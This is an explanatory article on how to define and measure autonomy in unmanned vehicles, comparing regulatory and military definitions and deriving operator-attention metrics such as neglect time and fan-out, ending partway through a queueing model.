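# How to define autonomy for unmanned systems: operator attention, plans, awareness and escalation

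## What an unmanned system is and what its autonomy consists of

An unmanned (or uncrewed) system is a powered vehicle with no human operator aboard, together with the control station and communication links through which people direct it. The vehicle may fly, drive, float or dive. Navies use unmanned systems to hunt for mines, border forces use them to keep watch, and rescue teams send them into collapsed buildings. These systems vary widely in how much human work they need. One may need a person at the controls from start to finish, while another needs only an instruction in the morning and a look at the results in the evening.

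These machines differ in autonomy, which is the system's ability to pursue an assigned goal by its own sensing, planning and decisions, within limits that people have set. That definition gives a buyer or a test engineer nothing to measure. A more measurable one uses four criteria, under which an unmanned system is autonomous to the extent that it needs little of its operator's attention, keeps to its plan, notices and reacts to what happens around it, and refers the right decisions to a human. The criteria have separate histories in robotics, aviation rules, military policy and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). Their combination here is a working synthesis that no standards body appears to have adopted, so anyone who wants to use it in a contract has to write it out in full.

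### The parts of the system

A hypothetical patrol aircraft illustrates the parts. It is unarmed and flies over coastal water for eight hours at 50 metres per second, covering 1,440 kilometres per patrol. One operator ashore looks after five of these aircraft, so each gets twelve minutes of attention an hour if the operator divides the time evenly. The control link has a two-second delay, during which the aircraft flies 100 metres, and it flies farther while the operator thinks.

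The vehicle is the aircraft. The control station consists of the computers and displays the operator uses to plan the patrol, send commands and receive data. The link carries commands to the aircraft and returns its status and sensor data. The operator directs or supervises the system from elsewhere. The decision maker has authority over a given decision and may be the operator or someone above the operator. On this patrol, the operator might be free to shift a search area, while only a duty officer could break off the patrol to follow a suspicious boat.

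People often use "drone" for both the vehicle and the whole system it belongs to. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) set out what the system includes in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, a document from a working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They count the control station and supporting equipment as part of the system whenever the vehicle needs them to reach its goals, even if the equipment is larger than the vehicle and has people in it. They exclude missiles, rockets and artillery. A vehicle that can also carry a driver counts as an unmanned system only while it runs without one.

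Shipping rules have moved in the same direction. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO, 2026), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the MASS Code, its first global code for autonomous and remotely operated commercial ships. Maritime regulation had mostly concerned the vessel. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, the classification society DNV reads the new code as covering a wider system made up of the ship, the remote operations centre, the digital link, and the people at both ends. Da Luz notes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the ship's master may work ashore and still be responsible for safe operation.

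With the boundary drawn this widely, designers can put a system's planning software on the vehicle or in the control station. The two may look alike to the operator until the link fails and a vehicle whose planner is ashore loses access to it. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005), a study for the US Navy and Marine Corps, describes a tradeoff in which more autonomy requires more processing and sensing but reduces the need for communications and staff.

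### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person makes the steering decisions continuously, or nearly so, and the vehicle initiates nothing on its own. Examples include a pilot flying a small multirotor with a handheld controller, a technician driving a bomb-disposal robot by watching its camera feed, and a ship's crew steering a mine-disposal vehicle. The terminology volume of NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* reserves "remote control" for an operator who watches the vehicle directly, and uses "teleoperation" when the operator relies on sensor feedback. Everyday usage ignores this distinction, and it matters little here because in both cases useful work soon stops when the operator looks away.

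Automation means carrying out a task by fixed rules set in advance, without choosing among courses of action. The usual example is an aircraft following waypoints, which are geographic points that someone entered before the flight. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the aircraft's motion, and the flight computer compares this with the commanded motion and adjusts the motors or control surfaces to correct the difference. The computer may do this many times a second and very well, but a person chose the route. An underwater vehicle that uses sonar to hold a set height above the seabed is a similar case. Another is the simplest kind of robotic follower on land, a truck that drives the same route as a vehicle ahead, whose driver has done most of the looking and thinking.

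Autonomy begins when a system selects its own course of action. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, requires that a system be able to compose different courses of action and select among them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. It gives the example of mine clearance at sea, in which an autonomous vehicle searches for and detects the mines and a crewed ship remotely operates a second vehicle to dispose of them. The National Research Council describes a US Army research ground vehicle that built a three-dimensional map from laser ranging and stereo cameras, then planned paths around obstacles towards its goal. The patrol aircraft would also qualify if it found fog over half its search area, searched the clear half first and came back later for the rest.

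All software follows rules, including software that plans. A route planner, for example, ranks candidate routes by a formula that somebody wrote. Autonomy differs from automation in how much the designers settled beforehand. Suppose the patrol aircraft loses its link. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What is an uncrewed aircraft* lists the usual preset responses: continue along the planned route, hold at a designated place, return towards a recovery point, or land. If engineers picked one of these before takeoff, the response is automation, however sophisticated it looks from the ground. If the aircraft weighs its fuel, the weather and the unsearched area before picking one, the response is autonomous by the Defense Science Board's test. A lookup table with a dozen conditions falls somewhere in between, and engineers could disagree about how to classify it.

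Published sources do not settle such arguments because they define autonomy differently. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) gives the aeroplane autopilot as an example of automation, while the National Research Council lists it under autonomous behaviours. *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2024) classes a vehicle that follows preset waypoints as automatic and reserves "autonomous" for one that makes decisions based on its surroundings and real-time status. If a contract asked only for "an autonomous aircraft", the supplier could therefore deliver one with just an autopilot and cite the National Research Council in support. This is a good reason for contracts to specify the required behaviour instead of relying on the word "autonomous".

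### The four criteria, and why each fails by itself

Stated as demands on the system, the criteria are these:

1. The system performs acceptably for long periods without its operator's attention, and takes little of the operator's time when it does need help.
2. The system carries out its plan, and departs from it only as far as people have permitted.
3. The system detects what matters around it, relates this to the mission, and reacts while a reaction can still help.
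4. The system passes to a human the decisions that belong to a human, and handles the others itself.

A machine may need little operator attention because it is capable or merely because its job is easy. Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to show the problem with defining autonomy only as the absence of human interaction. It runs a wash cycle without anyone touching it, but nobody thinks it is highly autonomous. The National Research Council makes the same point with a thermostat, which scores 100 percent on a scale of time without operator intervention but performs a trivial task.

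A missile on a fixed course follows its plan about as well as anything can, but it continues even when the plan no longer makes sense, because nothing on board can detect that conditions have changed. The patrol aircraft would have the same defect if it followed its planned track exactly into a thunderstorm.

A smoke alarm detects a hazard and reacts within seconds, but it pursues no goal and only alerts people, who must deal with the fire.

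A machine that asks about everything never oversteps its authority, but its questions can take more time than the operator has. Suppose each of the five patrol aircraft sends the operator one question a minute and each answer takes fifteen seconds. The operator would need 75 seconds of every minute to answer them all, so the queue grows and important questions wait behind unimportant ones.

Some definitions would drop the fourth criterion, escalation. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* defines autonomy as reaching a goal independently of human input. Read strictly, that definition counts every request to a human as a shortfall. But the paper also requires a system to detect when its goal conflicts with the rules that bind it, and to "fail" gracefully when that happens. The most graceful way to fail is often to hand the decision to a person with the authority to make it. The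 Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) goes further and holds that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level. If that is right, a definition has to cover when the system turns to them.

The four criteria also conflict with each other. Frequent questions to the human protect their authority but use up their attention. Reacting quickly to events takes the vehicle off its plan. If a requirement fixes only one criterion, the supplier can meet it by doing worse on the others, so all four need to be set together.

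Even together, the four criteria don't cover the difficulty of the job or of the place where it is done. A washing machine that stops when it senses a leak and messages its owner's phone arguably meets all four, though neither its job nor its surroundings are difficult. It needs no attention, runs its programme, reacts to trouble and refers the decision to a human. The requirement therefore also has to specify the job and the place.

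### Functions and operating conditions

Autonomy is best treated as a property of a function, such as navigating or identifying ships, under stated operating conditions. These conditions are the places, weather, traffic and tasks for which engineers designed the system and the authorities approved it. For example, people can test whether an aircraft navigates autonomously over open water, by day or night, in winds up to a stated limit, but the claim that the aircraft "is autonomous" is too vague to be true or false.

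The patrol aircraft might divide its work as follows.

| Function | The aircraft's part | The operator's part | Example of a condition that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Plans its route and changes it for weather | Sets the search area | Satellite positioning is available |
| Finding ships | Marks every vessel its sensors detect | Reviews the marks when convenient | The sea is calm enough for small boats to stand out |
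| Identifying ships | Sends images | Decides what each vessel is | The link can carry the images |

This aircraft is autonomous in navigating but not in identifying ships. Averaging the rows into one score would hide which row will require the operator's attention, the fact the operator most needs.

The main US studies reached much the same view. The National Research Council breaks a mission into phases and activities, each with its own mix of human and machine work, and concludes that no single number can describe the whole mission. The Defense Science Board added in 2012 that the mix can change during a mission, and that a person may control some functions while the computer runs others. An operator might fly the patrol aircraft by hand at takeoff and let it fly on its own an hour later. The European Defence Agency, which supports joint military projects among European Union states, calls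 this approach "autonomy as a function".

Treating each function separately also gives designers more choices. The National Research Council plotted several vehicles by degree of autonomy and complexity of mission, and most fell close to a single rising line. Its committee suspected that developers were assuming the two must go together, when a project could choose a modest vehicle with a great deal of autonomy, or the reverse. The line proves little, because the positions were the committee's rough estimates and the vehicles are now two decades old, but the argument for choosing deliberately does not depend on it.

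A claim of autonomy holds only under certain operating conditions, so these need to be specified as carefully as the functions. Huang and colleagues list what makes an environment harder: radio interference, missing position references, poor light, bad weather, sea state, and the number, type and intent of nearby objects. The same aircraft with the same software faces a different problem over a harbour mouth on a summer weekend than over open water ten kilometres out. Some of the hardest environments for the machine are also those where an operator can help least. The National Research Council observes that cities, forests and coastal waters often demand a high degree of autonomy because communications there are intermittent at best.

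### Who needs the definition

A buyer needs a definition of autonomy to write a requirement. In its 2012 report, the Defense Science Board found that many US military projects had divided tasks between person and computer implicitly, without examining the effects on users or costs. Forces in the field then had to add staff to work around the systems' limits. A buyer who wants one operator for five aircraft has to specify how much of the operator's attention each aircraft may take, for which functions and in what conditions. Otherwise, the expected saving may not be achieved in practice.

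The engineer needs the definition to divide the work between the aircraft and the operator. Each function in the table above could move towards either one, and each move changes the sensors, the link and the displays. If identification moved aboard, the aircraft would send fewer images but would need rules for the vessels it could not identify.

The certifier decides whether the system may operate, and the definition determines what the evidence must show. Eight uneventful hours over calm, empty water provide some evidence about navigation but almost none about how the system reacts to traffic. Once the functions and conditions are written down, the certifier can see which of them nobody has tested. The European Defence Agency hopes a shared vocabulary of this kind will allow safety assessments of particular functions. That is plausible, but the agency gives no measured results.

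The commander, or the civilian manager in the same position, needs to know which decisions have been delegated to the system. The Defense Science Board describes autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity that may act within specific boundaries, and a commander who does not know the boundaries cannot be said to have set them. The MASS Code puts a related duty on those responsible for an autonomous ship, aboard or ashore. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026), they should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify the decisions it initiates, and intervene or override it if required. With a two-second delay and four other aircraft to watch, the patrol operator could do that for only some decisions, and the commander has to know which ones before the aircraft takes off.

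## Choosing among the existing definitions

A buyer who needs a definition of autonomy can choose from many existing ones. *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013), a study for the research organisation MITRE, reviewed more than 100 planning documents from the US military and federal agencies. Only fourteen dealt specifically with autonomy, and they described it in different ways. In its 2010 document, the Air Force listed attributes of autonomous systems but declined to define the term. In 2012 the Defense Science Board called the effort to define autonomy "a waste of both time and money", because the definitions treated autonomy as a separate component when it is a capability of people and machines working together. The complaint is fair, but a buyer still has to put a definition in the contract, and a regulator may already have chosen the wording.

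### Definitions based on what the machine decides

Olson (2019), in *Autonomy Strategy and Roadmap*, a US Navy briefing, gives the wording of the US Joint Staff. It starts with the independence that humans grant a system to carry out a task. It then describes self-government, in which the system relies on its own situational awareness, planning and decisions. Finally, it calls autonomy a spectrum that people can adjust to the mission, the risk and the closeness of the teamwork between human and machine. (The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons separately.)

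This wording combines permission with ability, but a system can have one without the other. A patrol aircraft may be able to replan its route when its orders forbid it, or may have permission to replan but do it badly. A test engineer can measure the ability but has to look up the permission in the orders. An aviation working group of the standards body ASTM International handled this better in a 2019 technical report. Its definition requires an autonomous entity to have both the ability to determine a new course of action without a predefined plan and the authority to do so.

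The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) defines autonomy mainly by what a system can do. Under MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an autonomous system acts on high-level goals from human operators, perceives its surroundings and chooses among courses of action. It does not depend on human oversight, although oversight may be present. People may be able to predict its overall activity but not each action.

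The ministry's earlier wording was much more demanding. Airforce Technology reported that it required an autonomous weapons system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". There is no agreed test for whether a machine understands intent, whereas an engineer can check whether it acts on a goal. *Building Blocks for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), from the British defence laboratory Dstl, defines autonomy as a system's use of artificial intelligence to determine its own course of action. This definition is hard to apply consistently because engineers disagree about whether an ordinary route-search algorithm is artificial intelligence, so two aircraft that behave identically could end up in different classes.

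### Definitions based on whether a person can intervene

Aviation regulators have mostly defined autonomy by pilot intervention instead. In a 2011 circular, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, defined an autonomous aircraft as an unmanned aircraft that does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight. It defined an autonomous operation more loosely, as one in which a remotely piloted aircraft flies without such intervention. Under the EU's 2019 drone regulation (2019/947), an operation is autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene. A flight in which the pilot could have intervened but didn't would therefore be an autonomous operation under ICAO's definition but not under the EU's.

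Neither definition requires any intelligence. An aircraft with a fixed heading, a timer and no radio receiver would qualify as autonomous. That makes sense for a regulator whose main concern is whether someone can stop the flight, but it gives a buyer no information about what the aircraft can do.

JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts recommendations on unmanned aircraft, prefers to grade automation. Its 2023 method grades individual functions on six levels, from manual operation to full automation. At level 4, "manage by exception", the human does not have to watch the function, because the machine raises an alert when something goes wrong.

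In 2018 the International Maritime Organization adopted four degrees of autonomy for ships, which the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) sets out in full. At degree one, seafarers aboard operate a ship that has some automated processes. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers are still aboard. At degree three, people elsewhere control the ship and nobody is aboard. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes the decisions. A ship could therefore move from degree two to degree three when its crew left, with no change to its technology.

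The new MASS Code's definitions do not include these degrees. The adopted text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), applies "autonomous" to processes or equipment designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. For each mode of operation, the ship's documents identify which functions are autonomous, which are remotely operated and who supervises them. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument for cargo ships, and IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 January 2032 as the planned date for a binding version.

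In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) worked from a late draft and saw a contradiction between this definition and the code's demand for human oversight. Under the adopted text, the crew or remote operators should still always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. Much of the contradiction disappears if "without human intervention" describes how the equipment normally makes decisions, and people can still override it when needed.

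The table below compares the wording of each definition with the four criteria. "None" means the definition does not address that criterion, even if the body that issued it does so elsewhere.

| Definition | Operator attention | Keeping to the plan | Noticing and reacting | Referring decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Joint Staff, as shown in 2019 | Independence, with no measure | Own planning, with no limit on departures | Own situational awareness, with no time limit | None |
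| ALFUS, 2007 | Share of mission time that people spend intervening | Share of the plan that people make beforehand | Scope of awareness in space and time | Scale for how well the system chooses whom to contact |
| ICAO, 2011 | Pilot does not or cannot intervene | None | None | None |
| EU, 2019 | Pilot cannot intervene | None | None | None |
| JARUS, 2023 | Who performs and who monitors each function | None | None | Alert to the human at level 4 |
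| ASTM, 2019 | Independence, with no measure | New course of action where no plan exists | Understanding of surroundings, with no time limit | Authority required, with no rule for asking |
| IMO degrees, 2018 | Where the people are and whether they control the ship | None | None | None |
| MASS Code, 2026 | No intervention, under specified conditions | None | None | None |
| UK MOD, 2024 | No dependence on oversight | Choice among courses of action | Perception of surroundings, with no time limit | None |

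Only ALFUS defines a measure of the operator's attention, and it comes closest to covering all four criteria. But it does not specify a maximum reaction time or which decisions a human must make.

### How ALFUS works

ALFUS is a framework for describing and scoring systems, and it has no legal force. It defines autonomy as a system's own ability to achieve its assigned goals through integrated sensing, perceiving, analysing, communicating, planning, deciding and acting. Huang and colleagues call these seven abilities the root autonomous capabilities and left open whether learning should be added.

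The framework then describes a system along three axes.

Mission complexity covers the number of subtasks, the number of vehicles that must cooperate, the decisions involved and the awareness they require. It also includes the percentage of the mission the system can perform without a plan made beforehand.

Environmental complexity is based on a "solution ratio", the number of choices open to the vehicle divided by the number that meet the mission's objectives. On a wide, flat field every direction works, so the ratio is 1. If only three of 36 possible headings kept the patrol aircraft clear of storms and closed airspace, the ratio would be 12. If no choice works, the ratio is infinite. The ratio doesn't measure how hard a workable choice is to carry out, so the framework adds a grade of difficulty. For example, a bridge five percent wider than the vehicle may be the correct route, but it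 is harder to cross than a wide one.

Human independence covers the share of mission time that people spend intervening, the share of the plan they prepare, and their workload. It also covers the kind of instruction they give, from assigning a whole mission down to moving individual actuators. Another scale grades communication, from systems that rely on humans to decide what to communicate up to systems that identify the appropriate people and negotiate with them.

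To score a system, evaluators choose the relevant metrics and weight them. They break the mission into tasks and subtasks, score the lowest-level subtasks, and combine the scores by weighted average, level by level, to get a mission score on each axis.

This can easily go wrong, as the document's own worked example shows. A subtask scores 6 on one metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. The example gives the average as (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8, but a weighted average should be divided by the sum of the weights, 2.2, which gives 7.1. By the example's method, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11 on a scale that ends at 10. Huang and colleagues hadn't settled how weights should add up, and elsewhere they allow only weights of zero and one until guidelines exist.

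The larger problem is that averaging, even with correct arithmetic, lets a strength hide a weakness. If a vehicle plans very well but perceives poorly, it bases its plans on bad information. Huang and colleagues recommend using the lower of the two scores in such a case.

The same reasoning made them doubt a single index for the whole system. They thought the three axes could be averaged into one number, but that the result would probably be too simple to convey what a system can do. They list three designs whose scores for mission, environment and independence are 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. Each set adds up to 15, although the machines are very different. In an appendix, they try out a scale from 0 to 10, on which levels 1 to 9 come from adding three scores between zero and three. A vehicle under full remote control (zero for independence) would reach level 6 if it scored three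 for both mission and environment, the same level as a vehicle that scored two on every axis.

The working group also changed what it meant by "level of autonomy". At its first workshop in 2003, the phrase meant the position on all three axes together. The group later restricted it to human independence and renamed the three-axis description "contextual autonomous capability". The new name makes it harder to quote a level without the mission and surroundings that give it meaning. The group considered whether a fully autonomous ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous unmanned system. It does on human independence alone, so the other two axes are necessary. According to Huang (2004), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I*, the group later formed a subcommittee of the engineering society SAE.

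The new name has not prevented confusion. An article from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, placed two aircraft on the three axes. It rated a slow, long-endurance surveillance drone low on autonomy because its mission and surroundings are complex and people make its decisions. It rated a hypersonic strike vehicle, then still at the demonstration stage, high because a smart autopilot could fly its simpler mission. These ratings are coherent as statements about human independence. But the same article calls a cruise missile's autopilot flight automation rather than autonomy, and it compares the hypersonic vehicle's mission to a cruise missile's.

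### Numbered levels, from undersea robots to cars

Most people meet the subject through a numbered scale. The best-known ancestor is the one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. The National Academies reproduce a version that the American Bureau of Shipping uses, with these ten steps:

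1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the human.
8. It informs the human only if asked.
9. It informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

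Other industries have adapted the idea. SAE's scale for cars runs from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where the car can drive itself in all conditions. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car requests it. At level 4 the driver doesn't need to take over as long as the car stays within its operating conditions. The Navy briefing has a four-step scale for aircraft control: one pilot flies one aircraft, one pilot updates the routes of several, a supervisor oversees about twelve, and an "executive" gives orders such as "follow that ship" while the software generates the routes.

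### The dispute over levels

Levels are easy to communicate. The military users in the ALFUS group wanted a simple way to explain autonomy requirements to decision makers, who would not read three sets of metrics. Levels are also useful in regulation, because a regulator can attach a duty to the boundary between two levels. For example, a car's driver has to watch the road at level 2 but not at level 3.

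Critics object that one number merges separate functions. Steps 2 to 4 of the ten-step scale concern who generates the options, steps 5 and 6 concern consent, and steps 7 to 9 mostly concern what the human is told afterwards. A machine could generate every option and still need approval for each action, or choose its own actions and report all of them. Designers have responded by giving each function its own level. Under the British marine industry's code of practice, as summarised by the National Academies, levels of control may differ between functions on the same vessel. The classification society Bureau Veritas goes further and divides each of its five degrees into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and starting the action. These are good fixes, but they replace the single number with a profile of levels for different functions.

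A level also leaves out context, as the ant example shows. SAE addresses this by tying each driving level to stated operating conditions, so a shuttle rated level 4 on one campus is not thereby rated level 4 on the motorway. This works if people quote the conditions along with the level, but sales material and headlines often omit them.

The remaining complaint is that a numbered scale suggests that higher is better. SAE's standard states that its numbers do not rank merit, but this disclaimer does little to stop readers from assuming they do. Even the National Academies present ALFUS's four modes of operation (remote control, teleoperation, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous) as four rising levels, although Huang and colleagues distinguish modes from levels. Giving the patrol aircraft a higher level of autonomy in identifying ships could make the design worse if its errors sent patrol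 boats after the wrong vessels.

*Coming to Terms* (Newman, 2020) rejects levels of autonomy. In Newman's view, a system performs a given task either autonomously or under supervision. Developers build automation, which can have levels, and the user grants autonomy by trusting the machine enough to stop supervising it. A person who watches and is able and willing to step in is supervising, even without touching the controls. If the patrol operator supervised each aircraft for twelve minutes an hour, each would operate autonomously for the other 48 minutes by Newman's test, with no change to its software.

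Newman is right that trust affects how much attention a system saves, since an operator who distrusts an aircraft will watch it whatever its specification. But a supplier can't promise in a contract how a future operator will behave, so Newman's test doesn't work as a purchasing requirement. Levels of autonomy are useful as labels for an existing profile, and in rules that define each boundary between levels by a duty, but they are a poor starting point for a design.

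### One aircraft under three definitions

The patrol aircraft plans its own route and marks the vessels it detects, while its operator identifies them and can redirect the aircraft at any time. How the aircraft is classified depends on the definition of autonomy.

Under the EU regulation, the aircraft's operation is not autonomous, because the remote pilot can intervene. Losing the link would not make it autonomous, since guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency excludes flight phases in which a failed connection prevents the pilot from intervening.

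Under the MOD's description, the aircraft navigates autonomously, even with an operator present, because it receives a search area, perceives the weather and chooses among routes. It does not identify ships autonomously, since it only sends images.

ALFUS describes the aircraft's autonomy with a profile. Twelve minutes of attention an hour is 20 percent of mission time, which is within the framework's band of 6 to 35 percent for levels 7 to 9 of human independence. But a person decides what every ship is, and the framework's summary puts "human decides" at levels 1 to 3. The two indicators give different levels because the first covers the whole aircraft and the second covers a single function. Environmental complexity would be low over calm, empty water.

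The answers differ because each definition depends on different facts. If engineers removed the command receiver, the operation would become autonomous under the EU regulation, but the MOD's classification of the aircraft's navigation would stay the same. If they kept the receiver but replaced the route planner with fixed waypoints, the navigation would no longer count as autonomous under the MOD's description, and the EU classification would not change. If the operator moved the patrol to a crowded harbour approach, only the ALFUS profile would change. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell a European regulator that the aircraft's operation is not autonomous and tell a defence customer that its navigation is autonomous.

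### A procedure for choosing or writing a definition

1. State the purpose. An applicant for flight permission has to use the regulator's definition, whatever its faults. Researchers comparing machines can use the ALFUS axes separately, without adding them up. For a contract, it is usually safer to write a definition than to borrow one, and to note beside it how the regulator would classify the same system.
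2. Name the function, such as "navigates within an assigned search area". Each function that the buyer cares about needs its own entry.
3. State the operating conditions, including the area, weather, traffic, link and positioning signals. The MASS Code offers a useful model here, because it requires an autonomous system to be able to detect whether it is still within its design conditions.
4. Set four values: the operator time the function may take, the departure from the plan that people permit, the time allowed for a reaction, and the decisions that the system must refer to a human. The last value needs a deadline for the answer and a default action if none comes.
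5. Try the draft on people who did not write it. Give two engineers the same description of a system and ask whether it complies. If they disagree, the wording needs more work.

For the patrol aircraft's navigation, the result might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

*Over open water, by day or night, in winds up to 15 metres per second and with satellite positioning available, the aircraft navigates its assigned search area for eight hours. It takes no more than eight minutes of the operator's time in any hour. It may leave its planned track by up to two kilometres without asking. It begins to avoid a storm or another aircraft within ten seconds of detecting it. It asks the operator before leaving the search area and, if it receives no answer within 60 seconds, stays inside.*

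A test engineer can check each sentence and use simple arithmetic to see whether they are consistent. Five aircraft at eight minutes each would take 40 minutes of the operator's hour, leaving 20 for identifying ships and other work. An aircraft flies 500 metres during ten seconds of reaction time and three kilometres during a 60-second wait for an answer. If it is flying straight towards the edge of its search area, it has to ask at least three kilometres before the edge, plus the distance it needs to turn.

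## Measuring how much operator attention the system needs

The sample requirement for the patrol aircraft allows it eight minutes of the operator's time in any hour. An engineer choosing that figure, or testing an aircraft against it, has to know how long the aircraft can manage without its operator and how long the operator then needs to correct what has gone wrong. The usual way of combining these two times comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They wanted robots that get more done with the same amount of human attention, and considered robots that need no human at all an "interesting but ultimately marginal goal".

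### From the neglect curve to fan-out

The derivation starts with a measure of how well the robot is currently doing its task. For a robot driving to a target, this could be how fast the remaining distance shrinks. Plotting the measure against the time since the operator last attended to the robot gives the neglect curve. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate it with a simple robot that follows a compass heading until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. On any one leg, the curve drops in a single step from full speed to zero. Some legs are longer than others, so the average over many legs slopes downwards.

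The engineer then chooses the lowest acceptable effectiveness. Neglect time (NT) is how long the curve takes to fall to that level, so a higher threshold shortens it. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. In the simple robot's world, the density of obstacles changes the curve but the size of the area does not. The patrol aircraft's neglect time would shrink in a busy shipping lane, but would stay the same if its search area doubled and the traffic was no denser.

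The other quantity is interaction effort (IE). Olsen and Goodrich treat it as a relative score without units, because an observer cannot tell whether an operator is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. For the patrol aircraft, it is simpler to use interaction time in minutes. This covers choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands. Choosing takes no time with one robot, but takes longer as the fleet grows.

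A robot that alternates between neglect and interaction repeats a cycle of length IE + NT. Three measures follow from this:

- Attention demand = IE / (IE + NT). This is the fraction of the operator's time that one robot uses.
- Free time = 1 − attention demand.
- Fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (IE + NT) / IE. This is the number of identical robots that one operator could run at once.

Suppose the patrol aircraft navigates acceptably for 18 minutes before it needs its operator, who then spends two minutes on it. The cycle lasts 20 minutes, so attention demand is 2/20 = 0.1, free time is 0.9 and fan-out is 10. While one aircraft flies alone for 18 minutes, the operator can spend two minutes on each of nine others. Each aircraft needs six minutes of attention an hour, which is within the required limit of eight.

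A vehicle under remote control is at the other extreme. Its neglect time is close to zero, so its attention demand is close to 1 and the operator can run only one vehicle at a time.

A longer neglect time does not always raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but the operator would lose that gain in the time spent composing the orders. If a new planner doubled the patrol aircraft's neglect time to 36 minutes but tripled the interaction time to 6 minutes, fan-out would fall from 10 to 7.

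The fan-out formula assumes identical robots with independent tasks. For mixed teams, *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses a feasibility check that requires each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. If one of the five patrol aircraft had a fault that took 20 minutes to fix, the team would fail this check, because the other four can manage alone for only 18 minutes.

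### Measuring free time with a second task

Free time is hard to observe directly, so experimenters give the operator a second task. In an example from Olsen and Goodrich, the operator guides a robot to its target while counting bullfinches along the way. If a new control display lets the operator count more birds without delaying the robot, the robot must need less attention. The second task could also be mental arithmetic or sorting email.

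Interaction effort can be calculated from neglect time and free time by rearranging the formulas: IE = NT × (1 − free time) / free time. A neglect time of 18 minutes and a free time of 0.9 again give an interaction effort of two minutes. A bird count is only a proxy for free time, so the method is better at ranking two displays than at giving a time in minutes. A tester could estimate free time more accurately by comparing the operator's score with the same person's score when there is no robot to supervise.

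Crandall and colleagues used second tasks to trace the neglect curve. Forty students drove simulated robots through mazes in 120 ten-minute sessions. When a student finished with one robot, the software locked it for a set period and assigned the student arithmetic or a second robot, so the experimenters could see how far the first robot's performance dropped. Robots that had been given a series of waypoints still worked at about 40 percent of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect. Robots that took one instruction per junction, or that students steered by joystick, were at or near zero by then.

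Eight people repeated the exercise with a real robot in a condemned building, playing Tetris as the second task. The robot again tolerated neglect better with the waypoint scheme, but it estimated its position inaccurately, and the junction-by-junction scheme had higher peak performance, an advantage that had not appeared in the simulator. A supplier who measures neglect time only in simulation may therefore report a figure that the real vehicle cannot match.

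### How slowing the robot improves the score

A slow robot takes longer to reach the point where it needs help. Olsen and Goodrich warn that designers can therefore increase neglect time by slowing the robot down, without making it more capable. This makes the result worse if the task is to reach a target quickly, but it might be sensible if the task is to study the rocks and trees along the way.

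Suppose the patrol aircraft needs new instructions whenever it reaches a new stretch of coast, so its neglect time depends on the distance it flies. In 18 minutes at 50 metres per second, it covers 54 kilometres. At half the speed, the same distance takes 36 minutes, so attention demand falls from 0.1 to 0.053 and fan-out rises from 10 to 19. But the aircraft now searches about half as much sea per patrol, and each minute of the operator's attention yields 28.5 kilometres of flying instead of 30. The buyer would need almost twice as many aircraft to get the same work from the operator. A requirement for neglect time should therefore specify the speed, or the area to search per hour, at which the supplier measures it.

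### When several aircraft need help at once

A fan-out of 10 depends on the aircraft needing attention one at a time. If every aircraft requested it on schedule, one operator could serve all ten without keeping any waiting. In practice, requests come at irregular times, and some take longer to resolve than others.

A standard queueing model shows how much this matters. It assumes that neglect and interaction times vary randomly around means of 18 and two minutes, following exponential distributions, in which short times are common and a few are very long. One operator takes the requests in order. Let N be the number of aircraft in the fleet and n the number that are waiting or receiving help. The other N − n aircraft generate requests at a combined rate of (N − n)/18 per minute, and the operator completes them at a rate of 1/2 per minute. In the long run, moves from n to n + 1 must balance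 moves back, so

P(n + 1) = P(n) × (N − n)/9,

where P(n) is the probability that n aircraft need the operator. All the probabilities add up to 1, which fixes P(0), the chance that the operator has nothing to do.

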